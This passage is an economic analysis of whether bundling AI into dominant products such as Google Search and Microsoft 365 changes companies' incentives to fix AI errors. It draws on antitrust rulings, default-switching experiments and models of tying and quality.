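# How bundling AI into dominant products changes the incentive to fix its errors

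## Bundled AI and the pressure to fix errors

Companies supply much of today's artificial intelligence (AI) inside products that people already use. Google places an AI-written answer, called an AI Overview, above its search results, and Microsoft has built its assistant, Copilot, into Windows and its office software. Economists call this practice bundling. It spreads a new feature quickly because the product already has users. It also means that many people encounter AI they didn't choose, which may change how hard its maker works to fix its errors.

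*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna et al., 2026) describes a Google search, run in September 2026, for a question like whether a parent should call a doctor after her child bumps their head. The AI Overview included an instruction to keep the child awake, which appeared on none of the pages it cited. The paper classed the instruction as unsupported, not as false. If it were false and a parent found out later, she may well still use Google the next day to look up a bus timetable, because she goes there for web pages and the AI's answer is an addition to them. If she had got the same bad advice from ChatGPT, in an app she uses only for answers, she would have little reason to open it once she stopped trusting them. She could also easily download a rival such as Claude.

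### The terms

The host product is the one people had first, such as Google Search, Windows or Microsoft 365 (a subscription package of Word, Excel, Outlook and other office programs). A built-in feature is AI that appears or runs inside the host product without the user choosing it. A standalone assistant is an AI product that people seek out and open for itself, such as ChatGPT or Claude. A default is the option a user gets by doing nothing. Some defaults are easy to change, such as a browser's initial search engine, and some are not.

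Bundling AI means supplying an AI feature as part of a product people already have, with or without a higher price. Tying is the strict version, in which the seller refuses to supply one thing without the other, as when a restaurant won't serve the main course to anyone who declines the soup.

In May 2026 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority opened an investigation into whether Microsoft's bundling of Windows, Word, Excel, Teams, Copilot and related products is uncompetitive, according to Engadget's *UK antitrust regulator is officially investigating Microsoft Office* (2026). The authority's stated concerns are choice, innovation and prices. Error correction is a separate issue, because a bundle could weaken or strengthen a company's incentive to fix its AI even if it shuts out no competitor.

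### Three forms of bundling and the ways out of them

AI Overviews appear without users asking for them, and Google's help page, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, describes them as a core feature of Search that users cannot turn off. After running a search, a user can choose a "Web" filter to see only links. Agnoli and colleagues call this an opt-out arrangement, though it is an odd one, since users can opt out only after they search. Corbett (2026), in *You Can't Turn Off Google's AI Search, But You Can Avoid It*, offers two workarounds that avoid much of the AI but not all of it. A month later, in November 2026, Tangermann (2026), in *It's Awful That Google Won't Just Let Users Turn Off AI Overviews*, was still complaining that users could not turn the feature off.

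Users are also unlikely to avoid the feature by chance. Agnoli and colleagues got an AI Overview for 96.4% of some 3,600 health questions. In *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) got one for 84% of their queries about baby care and pregnancy. Both samples consist largely of fully worded questions, so neither rate applies to searches such as the name of a shop. Users don't buy AI Overviews, so they have no purchase to cancel. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has described the company's approach to AI in Search as building the experience first, "followed by monetization", a remark that Rijo (2026) highlighted for advertisers in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*.

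The Copilot app in Windows, by contrast, comes preinstalled but answers only when the user opens it and asks. A user who dislikes it can ignore or remove it and keep Windows. This makes it similar to a standalone assistant, except that some people will use Copilot because it was already there, without having compared it with anything else.

Copilot in Microsoft 365 is part of a paid subscription, and how easily a business can drop it depends on the contract. A business that buys a Copilot licence on top of its office software can later cancel the licence and keep Word and Excel. The E7 suite, however, combines Copilot with security products, a control system for AI agents and everything in the cheaper E5 licence, according to *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026), so a customer who wants to drop Copilot has to renegotiate the package. In either case, the people who encounter Copilot's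 errors often don't decide whether their employer keeps paying for it. NHS England, for example, is rolling Copilot out to 505,000 clinicians and staff, who can ignore it but can't cancel the subscription.

### How many people the built-in features reach

| AI product | How people meet it | Reach | Date and source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Overviews | Unasked, above search results | Over 2.5 billion monthly users | May 2026, Pichai |
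| AI Mode | Conversational search inside Google Search | Over 1 billion monthly users | July 2026, Pichai |
| AI features across Microsoft's products | Mixed | About 900 million monthly users | October 2025, CIO Dive |
| Microsoft's Copilot products | Mixed | 150 million monthly users | October 2025, CIO Dive |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Paid licence within office software | Over 30 million seats | July 2026, Microsoft |
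| Gemini app | Opened for itself | Over 1 billion monthly users | October 2026, Rijo |

In a single speech, *I/O 2026*, Pichai (2026) credited AI Overviews with over 2.5 billion monthly users and the Gemini app, Google's own assistant, with more than 900 million. AI Overviews, which nobody has to open, therefore had nearly three times as many users. Their rapid growth would also be hard to explain without Google Search. Google released them in the United States in May 2024, and by the middle of 2025, as Hu and colleagues recount, they had more than 2 billion monthly users. Google has 13 products with over a billion users each, so it can bundle AI into others in the same way.

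Built-in and standalone AI products are getting harder to tell apart. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) announced that Google had combined AI Overviews and AI Mode into one search experience, so a person may start with an AI answer they didn't request and then choose to continue into a conversation. The Gemini app is also hard to classify, because people open it themselves but it comes preinstalled on many Android phones.

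Microsoft's figures need more care because they count different things. CIO Dive reported both October 2025 figures from the same earnings call, and the gap between them suggests that most of the 900 million encountered AI in features without the Copilot name. The 30 million that Microsoft (2026) gave investors in July counts paid licences, whether or not anyone uses them. *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results* (Redmond, 2026) puts paid Microsoft 365 seats at 470 million, so about one seat in sixteen has the paid Copilot. Microsoft gave no newer user total in October 2026, though according to Millward it did report that daily users had risen by nearly half in a quarter.

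A "user" of AI Overviews is presumably anyone whose results page included one, so the figure counts how many people were shown an answer, not how many wanted it, read it or believed it.

### Exit and voice

The usual terms for how customers respond when a product gets worse come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Customers can exit, meaning they stop buying, or use voice, meaning they stay and complain to management or to anyone who will listen. Both can alert a firm. When customers exit, managers see sales fall but don't learn why. Complaints explain the problem, but complaining takes time and works only if managers have some reason to listen. In Hirschman's account, loyalty matters largely because it delays exit and so gives voice longer to work.

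Providers do not always fix problems sooner when customers can leave more easily. Hirschman began by asking why the Nigerian railways stayed bad even though lorries competed with them for freight. He concluded that the shippers who cared most about quality, and would have complained most forcefully, had switched to lorries, while the state covered the railways' losses. Managers therefore heard fewer complaints and barely felt the missing revenue. Customers who have nowhere else to go can only complain, so they may complain more.

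Bundling lets users abandon an AI feature without abandoning the product that contains it. A searcher can scroll past Google's AI Overview or move to another search engine, whereas with a standalone assistant, leaving the feature means leaving the product. Someone who only scrolls past still uses Google and sees its advertisements, so this is a much weaker signal than a closed account would be.

People can still complain about AI that is bundled into another product, and they don't have to be customers to do so, since a journalist or researcher can publicise a bad answer as easily as the person who received it. But someone has to notice the error first, and a user who never learns that an answer was bad will neither complain nor leave over it. Agnoli and colleagues summarise earlier research as finding that people rarely check an AI Overview against its sources. Users can sometimes spot a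 problem from the results page itself, because Google also shows featured snippets, which are passages lifted from a single web page. Hu and colleagues found that the AI Overview and the snippet were inconsistent in 33% of the cases where both appeared, but both appeared for only 22% of queries, so most searches offered no such comparison.

### What counts as a fix

Remediation is anything a company does about a reported failure, from blocking one answer to rebuilding or withdrawing the feature. How thorough the repair is matters a great deal, as a hypothetical case shows.

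Suppose a built-in AI feature assures a user that rice left on the stove overnight is safe after thorough reheating. The rice may be unsafe, because bacteria that grow in cooked rice can leave a toxin that survives the heat. A newspaper prints a screenshot, and by the evening the company's engineers have blocked AI answers to that query. This case-level fix removes the reported example but not its cause, so someone who asks the next morning about pilaf left out overnight gets the same advice.

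A general fix lowers the rate of a whole kind of error, including the cases nobody reported. To make one, the engineers would look for the cause. Perhaps the system had given more weight to a popular cooking forum than to food-safety agencies. They would change how it selects sources for such questions, test it on several thousand food questions that nobody had complained about, and check whether the share of dangerous answers had fallen.

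A case-level fix is often the right first step, since it takes only hours and the bad answer does harm until it is removed. But an outsider can't easily tell whether the company stopped there, because anyone who repeats the newspaper's query will find the bad answer gone either way.

General fixes are also harder for AI than for ordinary software. If a calendar program skips 29 February, a programmer can reproduce the fault, find and correct the faulty line, and add a test so that it doesn't come back. The language models behind all these features produce text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, using billions of numbers set during training, so there is no line containing the advice about rice for a programmer to correct.

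An AI model's answers vary because it usually chooses words partly at random, and in a search product the web pages it draws on also change. If a piece of bad advice comes up on average once in a hundred tries, an engineer who runs the query a hundred times still has a 37% chance of never seeing it (0.99^100). Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 300 tries for a single wording of one question.

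The same misconception about heat and toxins can also come up in questions about pilaf, sushi, lunch boxes or a slow cooker that lost power, and in every language the feature supports. A filter that matches the reported phrase catches almost none of these other wordings.

Fixing one error can cause others. The parameters that produce a model's answer about leftover rice also produce its other answers, so training it to be more cautious about leftovers may make it warn people against soup that is safe to eat, or refuse to answer questions about food. Engineers therefore have to retest what used to work. The repair and retesting cost money and take skilled workers' time, which a company will weigh against any revenue the repair brings in.

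### The question and two hypotheses

Every company that sells AI fixes some errors. The question is whether a company fixes fewer errors, or fixes them later or less thoroughly, when its AI comes inside a product people already have than it would if people had to seek the AI out.

One hypothesis is that bundling weakens the pressure to fix errors. People stay with a search engine or an office suite mostly for reasons other than its AI, so few leave over a wrong answer, and those who ignore the feature still bring in money. The company therefore loses little by leaving an error unfixed. If this is right, errors should last longer in bundled features than in comparable standalone assistants, and companies should tend to respond to public complaints by fixing individual cases.

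The opposing hypothesis is that bundling increases the pressure to fix errors. The host product is worth far more to its owner than any one feature, and a bad enough feature could damage the whole product. Billions of people may see an error, and reporters and regulators already watch a company of that size. Fixing errors also costs less per user, since one general fix improves the answers everyone gets. On this view, bundled features should be fixed faster and more thoroughly than standalone products.

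The hypotheses conflict if they describe bundled AI in general, but each could hold for a different kind of error. A company faces pressure to fix an absurd answer that many people mock online, but hardly any to fix a wrong drug dose that looks plausible and that nobody questions.

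## When fixing an error pays the company

Both hypotheses depend on what a company loses by leaving an error alone. Suppose it knows of an error in its AI and could remove it with a general fix. If it cares only about profit, it will make the fix when

U × m × d + B + L > C

U is the number of users, m is the company's yearly profit per user, and d is the share of users who leave because of the error, so U × m × d is the yearly profit the company loses to the error. B is the brand damage and L is the legal cost that the fix avoids, and C is the cost of the fix.

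This formula is a simplification. A customer who leaves may stay away for more than a year, and someone who merely searches less also loses Google some advertising revenue. Engineers sometimes fix things because they dislike shipping bad work. But the formula still shows how bundling could either strengthen or weaken the incentive to fix errors.

### A worked example

The numbers below are invented. In each case the fix costs $3 million, each user brings in $20 a year, and B and L are zero.

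| | Standalone assistant | Bundled, very few leave | Bundled, slightly more leave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Users (U) | 10 million | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| Share who leave (d) | 2% | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| People who leave | 200,000 | 100,000 | 500,000 |
| Yearly margin lost | $4 million | $2 million | $10 million |
| Does the fix pay? | Yes | No | Yes |

The bundled product has a hundred times as many users, so bundling weakens the total incentive only if it cuts d, the share of users the error drives away, by more than a factor of a hundred, from 2% to below 0.02%. If margins are equal, the company's loss depends only on how many users leave. At a margin of $20 per user, a $3 million fix pays for itself once the error drives away more than 150,000 users, whether the product has 10 million users or a billion.

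A factor of a hundred probably overstates the bundle's advantage, because some assistants that people open themselves now have huge numbers of users too. AI Overviews had nearly three times as many users as the Gemini app in May 2026. If Google earned the same per user from both, d would only have to be about a third as large in Search as in the app for the incentive to be weaker in Search. Google probably earns more per search user, so d would have to be smaller still.

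The example also assumes that a fix costs the same however many people use the product. That is roughly true of retraining a model. Other repairs, such as having a second model check each answer before the user sees it, cost money every time the AI answers. Suppose those checks cost 5 cents per user per year. Both sides of the formula now grow with U, so U cancels out, and the fix pays if m × d is more than 5 cents. Since m × d is 40 cents for the standalone assistant and 1 cent for the bundle, even at the higher d, only the standalone company pays for the checks. For repairs like this, bundling weakens the incentive whenever it lowers d at all, unless it also raises the margin per user.

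### Harm to users

The formula leaves out the harm to people who receive the error, except where the company pays for it through B or L. Suppose the error does an average of 50 cents' worth of harm per user per year, most of it to a few people. The yearly total is $5 million for the standalone assistant and $500 million for the bundle.

The standalone company stands to lose $4 million, or 80% of the harm. The bundled company, at the higher d, stands to lose $10 million, or 2% of the harm. Its total incentive to fix the error is two and a half times as large, but the harm exceeds its loss by $490 million, compared with $1 million for the standalone company.

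The gap matters most for expensive fixes. If the fix cost $20 million, neither company would make it. The standalone company would be right not to, since the fix would cost four times the harm it prevented, but the bundled company would leave $500 million of harm in place to save $20 million.

Harm per user may well be lower in a bundle, because many people ignore the AI. But even at 5 cents per user instead of 50, the bundle would still do $50 million of harm, five times what its owner loses. Legal liability could narrow this gap by making the company compensate users for some of the harm.

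### Whose view of quality counts

In *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (1975), the economist Michael Spence studied a similar gap for a monopolist that chooses quality as well as price. Spence argues that prices don't show how much quality is worth to inframarginal customers, those who would buy anyway. The seller instead responds to the marginal buyer, who is nearly indifferent between buying and not buying.

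Glenn Ellison, in *Monopoly*, a set of MIT lecture slides, derives the result in a few lines. Number the potential buyers from 0 to 1 in order of keenness, and let buyer θ value a product of quality s at v(s, θ). To sell to a share q of them, the seller has to charge v(s, 1 − q), which is what the product is worth to the least keen person who buys it. If each unit costs c(s) to make, profit is

q × [v(s, 1 − q) − c(s)]

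The seller therefore raises quality until a further small improvement would add as much to the unit cost as to the marginal buyer's valuation. A planner maximizing total benefit would use the average buyer's valuation instead.

Suppose an office suite has three equally large groups of customers. Fixing an error in its AI is worth $30 a seat to law firms, $15 to accountants and nothing to trucking companies, which never use the AI. The trucking companies are the marginal buyers, so they switch to a cheaper suite if the seller raises the price to pay for the fix. If keeping them matters enough, the seller skips the fix, even though it would cost $5 a seat and is worth $15 a seat on average.

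The bias reverses if the marginal buyers are firms that use a rival's office software and might switch for the AI. The seller then cares more about the AI's quality than its average customer does. Bundling can change who the marginal buyer is. When Microsoft sells Copilot as a separate licence, the marginal buyer is deciding whether Copilot is worth the money. When Microsoft sells it in the E7 suite, the marginal buyer may be a company that mainly wants the security products.

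Ellison notes that the distortion disappears if all buyers are alike, because the marginal buyer is then also the average one. Ellison adds that a monopolist tends to sell to fewer and keener customers, which pushes quality back up. This effect probably does little to improve the AI in Google Search or Windows, since both reach far beyond AI enthusiasts.

Google Search is free to users, but a version of the argument still applies. Weyl (2010), in *A Price Theory of Multi-Sided Platforms*, extended Spence's result to businesses that connect different groups, such as searchers and advertisers. A profit-maximising platform considers the benefits that users bring one another only to the extent that marginal users receive them. Tan and Wright (2018), in *A Price Theory of Multi-sided Platforms: Comment*, later showed that Weyl had misstated some key formulas, which explain marginal incentives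 but not the total distortion in prices. The incentive to fix one more error is marginal, so the correction weakens this argument less than it weakens claims about prices. In Search, the marginal user is somebody close to switching search engines. Google gains little by improving its AI Overviews if advertisements are these users' main annoyance, but a lot if the AI answers are, though letting users turn the answers off might keep them just as well.

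*Why Tie A Product Consumers Do Not Use?* (Carlton, Gans and Waldman, 2007) showed that a monopolist sometimes gains by tying its main product to a complementary one that customers don't use. A company in that position has little commercial reason to improve the complementary product.

### Releasing early and repairing later

A large user base can also change when a company fixes errors. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2006) models a software firm that can spend longer removing bugs before release, or release early and patch the product afterwards. Writing a patch costs a fixed amount, while sending it to one more user costs almost nothing. A $3 million patch therefore costs 30 cents per user for a product with 10 million users, and 0.3 cents for one with a billion. A carmaker that recalls a faulty part has to pay to repair every car. In the model, a larger market leads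 the software firm to release earlier, with more bugs, and to patch later, but market size does not affect the quality of physical goods.

In the same model, a monopolist releases software later and with fewer bugs than would be best for society, presumably because people benefit from having even faulty software sooner and the monopolist can't charge them for all of that benefit. The model therefore doesn't show that widely used software is too buggy. In a 2003 version of the paper, Arora and colleagues added a competing firm and found that the firm with the more valuable product releases it earlier and with more bugs than a monopolist would, then invests more in patching.

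Applied to AI, the model suggests that bundled features should start out worse than standalone assistants but improve more. A comparison at launch might then favour the standalone assistants, and one a year later might favour the bundle. But this improvement depends on the company gaining something from later repairs. If almost nobody leaves over an error and it doesn't damage the brand, the company still has a reason to release early but little reason to fix the error later.

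### Rivals and investment

Bundling can also affect d indirectly, by weakening the products that users might leave for. Economists long doubted that a monopolist would gain from this. *Tying, Foreclosure, and Exclusion* (Whinston, 1989) quotes an example from the legal scholar Richard Posner. A customer will pay up to $1 for a unit of computing, which takes one second of machine time and ten punch cards that cost a cent each on the open market. The computer's owner can charge 90 cents for the machine time and let the customer buy cards elsewhere. If the owner instead requires the customer to buy its own cards at 10 cents each, it has to give the machine time away.

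Whinston showed that the argument fails if the second product has large fixed costs, so that a rival needs enough sales to survive. Suppose an office suite is worth $100 to every customer and costs $40 to supply, for a profit of $60. Supplying an AI assistant would cost the suite's owner $30 per customer, while a rival can supply an equally good one at a cost of $20. If the owner sells the two products separately, the rival wins the assistant market by charging just under $30 and earns nearly $10 per customer.

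Now the owner sells the suite and its assistant only as a bundle. Even if the rival cuts its price to $20, the owner can charge just under $120 for the bundle and every customer will take it, because choosing the rival's assistant means going without the suite. The owner makes about $50 per customer, less than the $60 it made from the suite alone, so bundling doesn't pay as long as the rival stays in business. But a rival with no sales can't cover its fixed costs. Once it closes, the owner can raise the price, and users have no other assistant to switch to.

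The result holds only if the owner commits itself to the bundle, for instance through the product's design. Bundling will not shut out the rival if many people want the assistant but have little use for the suite. And if the assistant is useless without the suite, the owner has no reason to drive out a better rival, since it can charge more for a suite that works with good add-ons. A tool that runs only inside Word is close to this case. *Tying with Network Effects* (Choi, Jeon and Whinston, 2025) later showed that when a product becomes more valuable as more people use it, tying can be the monopolist's best response even without commitment, and that it lowers the quality of rivals' products. The effect of tying on overall welfare is ambiguous.

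Tying also changes how much each firm spends on improvement. In Choi's model (*Antitrust Analysis of Tying Arrangements*, 2004), two firms invest in research that might lower their costs of making the second product. The research pays off only if the firm sells the product. Bundling makes that more likely for the bundler, which invests more, and less likely for the rival, which invests less. Choi finds this shift wasteful when research is cheap, because two firms trying different approaches are more likely to succeed than one. When research is expensive, one firm's research may be enough. A rival that has to enter both markets is worse off still. Choi and Stefanadis (*Tying, Investment, and the Dynamic Leverage Theory*, 2001) found that tying then makes successful entry less certain and discourages newcomers from investing.

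Choi's result supports the view that bundlers invest more, but it applies only partly to error correction. A cheaper way of running an AI model saves money on every answer, whether or not anyone notices. A more accurate answer earns the company something only if users or buyers respond to it, so d and the marginal buyer matter here too. A bundler might therefore invest heavily in its AI but spend most of the money on making it cheaper to run.

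Some disputed evidence suggests that a tied product can grow faster than its rivals even when it is worse. Kim and Luca (2019), in *Product Quality and Entering Through Tying*, studied Google's practice of showing only its own reviews of local businesses above its search results. They showed some people that version and others a version with reviews from several sites. Users preferred the mixture, yet Google's reviews grew faster than those of Yelp and TripAdvisor while Google was excluding those sites' reviews. Curto Millet, Lewis and Stoddart (2022), in *Local Search Quality*, replied that the experiment had compared the mixture with a degraded copy of Google's review box, which probably biased the result. Curto Millet worked for Google and the other two for economic consultancies, but their objection is serious. The growth figures don't depend on the experiment, though they can't show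 that tying caused the growth.

### Reasons to fix more

The simplest argument that bundling helps is that it spreads a fixed repair cost over more users, which the formula already includes. A large user base can also make C smaller, because more people run into each error and some of them report it. *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting* (August and Niculescu, 2013) quotes a 2002 memo by Steve Ballmer, then Microsoft's chief executive, who said error reports had let the company address 29% of errors in the first service pack for Windows XP and more than half of those in Office XP. But a computer can detect a program crash and offer to report it, while it has no such way of detecting a wrong drug dose in an AI answer.

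Central updates also lower the cost of fixing errors. Many users put off installing patches for ordinary software. August, Dao and Kim (2018), in *Market Segmentation and Software Security*, attribute this partly to users who control their own updates having too little incentive to apply them. Most built-in AI runs on the company's servers, so a repair reaches everybody at once, as does a faulty one. But ChatGPT runs on its maker's servers too, so this benefit applies to AI generally and gives bundled AI no particular advantage.

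A less obvious argument is that bundling can give customers more to withhold. Dana and Spier (2015), in *Do Tying, Bundling, and Other Purchase Restraints Increase Product Quality?*, consider a company that sells printers, whose quality buyers can't judge in advance, and ink, which anyone can make. If it sells only printers, it has already been paid by the time a buyer discovers a bad one. If it also requires buyers to use its own ink, at a profit, then a disappointed buyer stops buying ink and the company loses that income. Making good printers pays if

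P × [1/(1 − δ) − 1/(1 − δπ)] ≥ c

where P is the yearly profit on one customer's ink, δ is what a dollar earned next year is worth today, π is the chance that the owner of a bad printer gets through a year without noticing, and c is the extra cost of making a good one. With P at $10 and δ at 0.9, a bad printer costs the company about $82 in lost ink profits if π is 0.5, but only about $8 if π is 0.99. The incentive nearly disappears when faults are hard to notice, as many AI errors are.

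A Microsoft 365 subscription resembles the ink in that it brings in money every month and customers can cancel it. But ink is useless without a working printer, whereas Word still works well if Copilot is bad. To punish Microsoft for Copilot's errors, a customer would have to give up Word too. Customers are more likely to do that if they can't tell which part is at fault, and Dana and Spier (2018) found in *Bundling and quality assurance* that bundling is worth more to society in that situation. But AI features usually carry a label, so customers can easily blame the feature alone.

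### Which terms can be measured

U is the easiest term to find because companies publish user numbers. Outsiders can get a rough m from a company's accounts, but they rarely learn C, which the company's own engineers can at least estimate. Fines and settlements reveal L only afterwards, so the company has to base its decision on the L it expects. B is hard for anyone to measure.

For a bundled product, d may be the hardest term to estimate, because the values that matter are so small. Suppose 1% of users leave every year anyway. By the usual statistical standards, a company could detect an error that raised this to 3% by comparing two groups of about 800 users, one with the error and one without. To detect a rise to 1.01%, it would need two groups of nearly 16 million. Google has enough users for such a test, but the test would take a year and cover only one error. Managers of a bundled product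 will therefore usually have to guess d, and they can easily treat such a small number as zero, even though 0.05% was enough to justify the fix in the worked example.

Researchers can work around some of these gaps by measuring how quickly companies fix errors. *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) measured quality by how long vendors took to issue a patch, and found that competition affected how long they took.

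## Whether users leave a default product that gets worse

Google once made its own search results worse to find out how much revenue it would lose. *Memorandum Opinion* (2024), the US District Court for the District of Columbia's ruling that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, describes the experiment. The experiment comes close to measuring d, the share of users that an error drives away, for a default product used by billions, but Google recorded lost revenue, not lost users.

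### Google's 2020 experiment

For about three months in 2020, Google weakened some large components of its ranking system, including Navboost, which stores the results people clicked on after earlier searches, and one that dealt with synonyms. The changes lowered search quality by one point on IS, an internal scale based on human ratings. Pandu Nayak, a Google search executive, testified that removing Wikipedia from Google's index would lower the score by about half a point. In the experiment, global search revenue fell by between 0.66% and 0.99%.

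The Wikipedia comparison probably makes the damage sound worse than it felt to users. Someone looking for Facebook's login page doesn't need Wikipedia, and people who do need it can often find the same facts on another site. Ryan Moulton, an engineer who had worked on Google's rankings for more than 18 years, later said the comparison only gives an intuitive feel for the scale. As far as he knew, nobody had ever run a test without Wikipedia.

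The District Court concluded that Google could make its results significantly worse without losing significant revenue. It also relied on Google's admission that it changes Search without considering whether users will go to other specific search providers. The court took both as direct evidence of monopoly power, because a firm with strong competitors could not ignore the risk of losing users.

Google qualified this admission in the same passage, writing that it considers users' needs and knows that dissatisfied users will look for information elsewhere. The court overstated the experiment's result when it applied the law. It wrote that Google "would not lose search revenue" by significantly reducing quality, although it had found a loss of up to 1%.

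### What the loss was worth

Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported about $104 billion in revenue from search and related services for 2020. If Google had given everyone the worse results all year and the percentages had held, it would have lost between $690 million and $1.03 billion in revenue. The court found gross margins of 76% to 82%, so the lost gross profit would have been about $520 million to $840 million. Google spent $8.4 billion running its search engine that year, excluding payments to companies such as Apple for default placement. It could therefore have spent 6% more to prevent the decline and still earned more than if it had allowed it.

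The sums are much smaller for a single error. Suppose an error lowers quality by a thousandth of a point and revenue falls in proportion. Google then loses at most $840,000 a year in gross profit, less than the $3 million cost of the fix in the earlier example. Many errors must lower quality by even less. A wrong drug dose that appears in one search in a million would hardly change an average score, however much harm it did.

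The experiment gives Google a strong reason to prevent a broad decline in its results but a weak reason to fix a rare error, unless the same fix would also remove many other errors.

### Objections to the court's reading

Nayak told the court that the relationship between quality and revenue might not stay linear, and that Google might lose a lot more traffic if it made Search much worse. That is plausible, since people may put up with slightly worse results for years and then leave once the results fall below a rival's. The experiment can't show how much worse Search would have to get before that happened.

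Moulton objected more angrily, in posts that Search Engine Roundtable collected in May 2025. Moulton said that the judge had mistaken big numbers for small ones, and that people attempt fewer tasks when search results get worse. Moulton also shared a slide and said it showed "enormous user growth from ranking improvements". Moulton found it perverse to treat Google's experiments to improve its product as proof that it has no incentive to improve it.

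Moulton works for Google and so has an interest in the matter. Moulton set up the experiments but reported never having seen the effect on advertising revenue, because Google keeps revenue figures from its search engineers. Withholding the figures stops engineers from making results worse to sell more advertisements, but it also means they may not know how much revenue an error costs.

Two of Moulton's objections are technical and harder to dismiss. The first is that the quality score and the growth figures are both very noisy, so comparing them understates how much quality matters. The second is that short-term and long-term measures of use can move in opposite directions. If worse results force someone to search three times for a train timetable instead of once, Google gets more searches that day and can show more advertisements. If that person eventually gives up and installs the train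 company's app, the loss appears months later.

Three months may be too short to detect such losses, because people search largely out of habit. In a small Google study from 2015, 12 of 26 iPhone users did not notice that their search engine had changed from Google to Microsoft's Bing. Those who learned of the change were interested in switching back but in no great hurry. People who miss a change of search engine will probably also be slow to notice that their current one is getting worse.

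The experiment may also understate the loss. Companies usually run such tests on only some of their users. If Google did the same, nobody would have read in the news that its results were getting worse. A decline that everyone could see might have driven more people away.

### What happens when someone else changes the default

Mozilla has several times replaced Google as the default search engine in its Firefox browser with one that many users liked less. These changes show how people respond when their default suddenly becomes one they consider worse.

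From 2014 to 2017, Yahoo paid to be Firefox's default search engine. Google's share of Firefox searches abruptly fell from between 80% and 90% to between 60% and 70%, while Yahoo's rose from about 10% to 30%. Most searches still went to Google, even though users now had to take extra steps to reach it. During the contract, Yahoo also made its product worse by putting more advertisements on its results pages to earn back the $375 million a year it had guaranteed Mozilla. Mozilla eventually went back to Google, so the distributor, as well as users, punished the decline in quality.

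The District Court also lists smaller tests that Mozilla ran. In 2016 Mozilla made Bing the default for a group of users, and by the twelfth day Bing had kept 42% of their searches. That figure later dropped to between 20% and 35%. Yahoo kept only 16.5% in a test that year, while Bing still had 52.3% after two weeks in a 2017 test.

The most detailed test began in 2021 and covered 0.5% of desktop Firefox users. About 35.5% of the users Mozilla moved to Bing changed their default again, most of them on the first day. Those who stayed accounted for much less of the searching and clicked on far fewer ads. The heaviest users were the most likely to leave, so counting departures alone would have understated the commercial loss.

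Google appears to have doubted that iPhone users would readily look for a better search engine than the default. In 2016 it estimated that if Apple replaced Google as the default in Safari, Google would win back 70% of the lost searches on Macs but only 30% on iPhones. In 2020 it projected that losing the default would reduce its searches on iPhones and iPads by 60% to 80%, a loss of $28.2 billion to $32.7 billion in net revenue.

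Windows computers provide another test of whether users leave a default. They come with Microsoft's Edge browser, which uses Bing by default, yet Google has about 80% of searches on Windows. Most of Google's searches there go through its Chrome browser, which people have to download, but Google's share was just as high when Chrome first came out. Among Edge users, however, Bing has about 80% of searches. The court thought this showed the power of defaults. The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, disagrees. *A Critical Analysis of the Google Search Antitrust Decision*, its paper on the ruling, argues that people who prefer Google have mostly left Edge for Chrome, so those who remain would naturally use Bing.

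ICLE is right that the Edge figure proves little, because Edge users are a self-selected group. Mozilla's tests largely avoid this problem because Mozilla changed the default for people who were already using Firefox. The tests show that many people leave a default within days when they already know a product they prefer and can easily go back to it.

### A field experiment with Google and Bing

To find out why people stay with Google, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, paid some of them to leave. In March and April 2024 they recruited American desktop users through Prolific, an online survey panel, and 2,354 of them installed a browser extension that recorded their searches. The final analysis covers the 1,461 who met the study's conditions and kept the extension for two months. About 96% of them were Google users, whom the researchers assigned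 at random to these groups:

| Group | People analysed | What the researchers did | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control | 52 | Explained how to change bookmarks | Bing's share stayed at about 1% |
| Active choice | 149 | Asked people to choose a default search engine and helped them set it | 1.2% switched to Bing |
| Default change | 136 | Offered $10 to use Bing for two days, then left people alone | 81% accepted, and Bing still had 46% of their searches after two months |
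| Switch bonus, $1 | 74 | Offered $1 to use Bing for two weeks, then asked people to choose again | Bing had 31% of searches during the trial |
| Switch bonus, $10 | 895 | Made the same offer for $10 | Bing had 64% during the trial, where the researchers left its results unaltered |
| Switch bonus, $25 | 90 | Made the same offer for $25 | Bing had 74% during the trial |

Almost everyone in the active-choice group, who were only asked to choose a search engine, chose Google. But of the people who switched to Bing for $10, 33% kept it after the payments ended and they had to choose again. In the last week of the study, Bing had 22% of the paid group's searches, including those of people who refused the offer, against 2.5% in the active-choice group, so the difference is not just that people who took the money already liked Bing more. Of the people who actively decided to stay with Bing, 66%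 said in an exit survey that it was better than they had expected.

Many people had therefore stayed with Google partly because they underestimated an alternative they had never properly tried. This misjudgment protects a default product when it gets worse. If Google's results declined to the level of Bing's, a user who wrongly thought Bing was terrible would still see no reason to switch.

Nobody reminded the default-change group to switch back after their two days with Bing. Among those still using it at the end, 38% said they preferred it and 42% said they had forgotten to go back or hadn't bothered. From patterns like this, Allcott and colleagues estimate that 34% of users (95% confidence interval 20% to 41%) are persistently inattentive, meaning that they keep whatever search engine they have even if they would strongly prefer the other. By contrast, they estimate the cost of changing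 the setting at less than a cent.

If a third of users never pay attention, the incentive to fix errors would weaken only modestly. An error that would drive away 2% of attentive users would still drive away about 1.3% of all users. That reduces d by a third, far less than the hundredfold cut that would have weakened the total incentive in the worked example.

Another result suggests that many users could leave over something small. A payment of $1 was enough to give Bing 31% of searches for two weeks, so many people must be nearly indifferent between Bing and Google, though others refused even $25. In the researchers' model, two weeks' experience with Bing raised its value to a typical Chrome user by only 21 cents per fortnight, yet that changed many people's choice. These are the marginal users a profit-seeking company has to worry about, provided that they notice when its product gets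 worse and know what the alternative is like.

The study covered only desktop computers, where changing the default is easier than on a phone, and its participants were younger, better educated and richer than the average American adult. They had also signed up to do tasks online for money, so they may have cared more about a dollar than most people do.

### Making Bing worse

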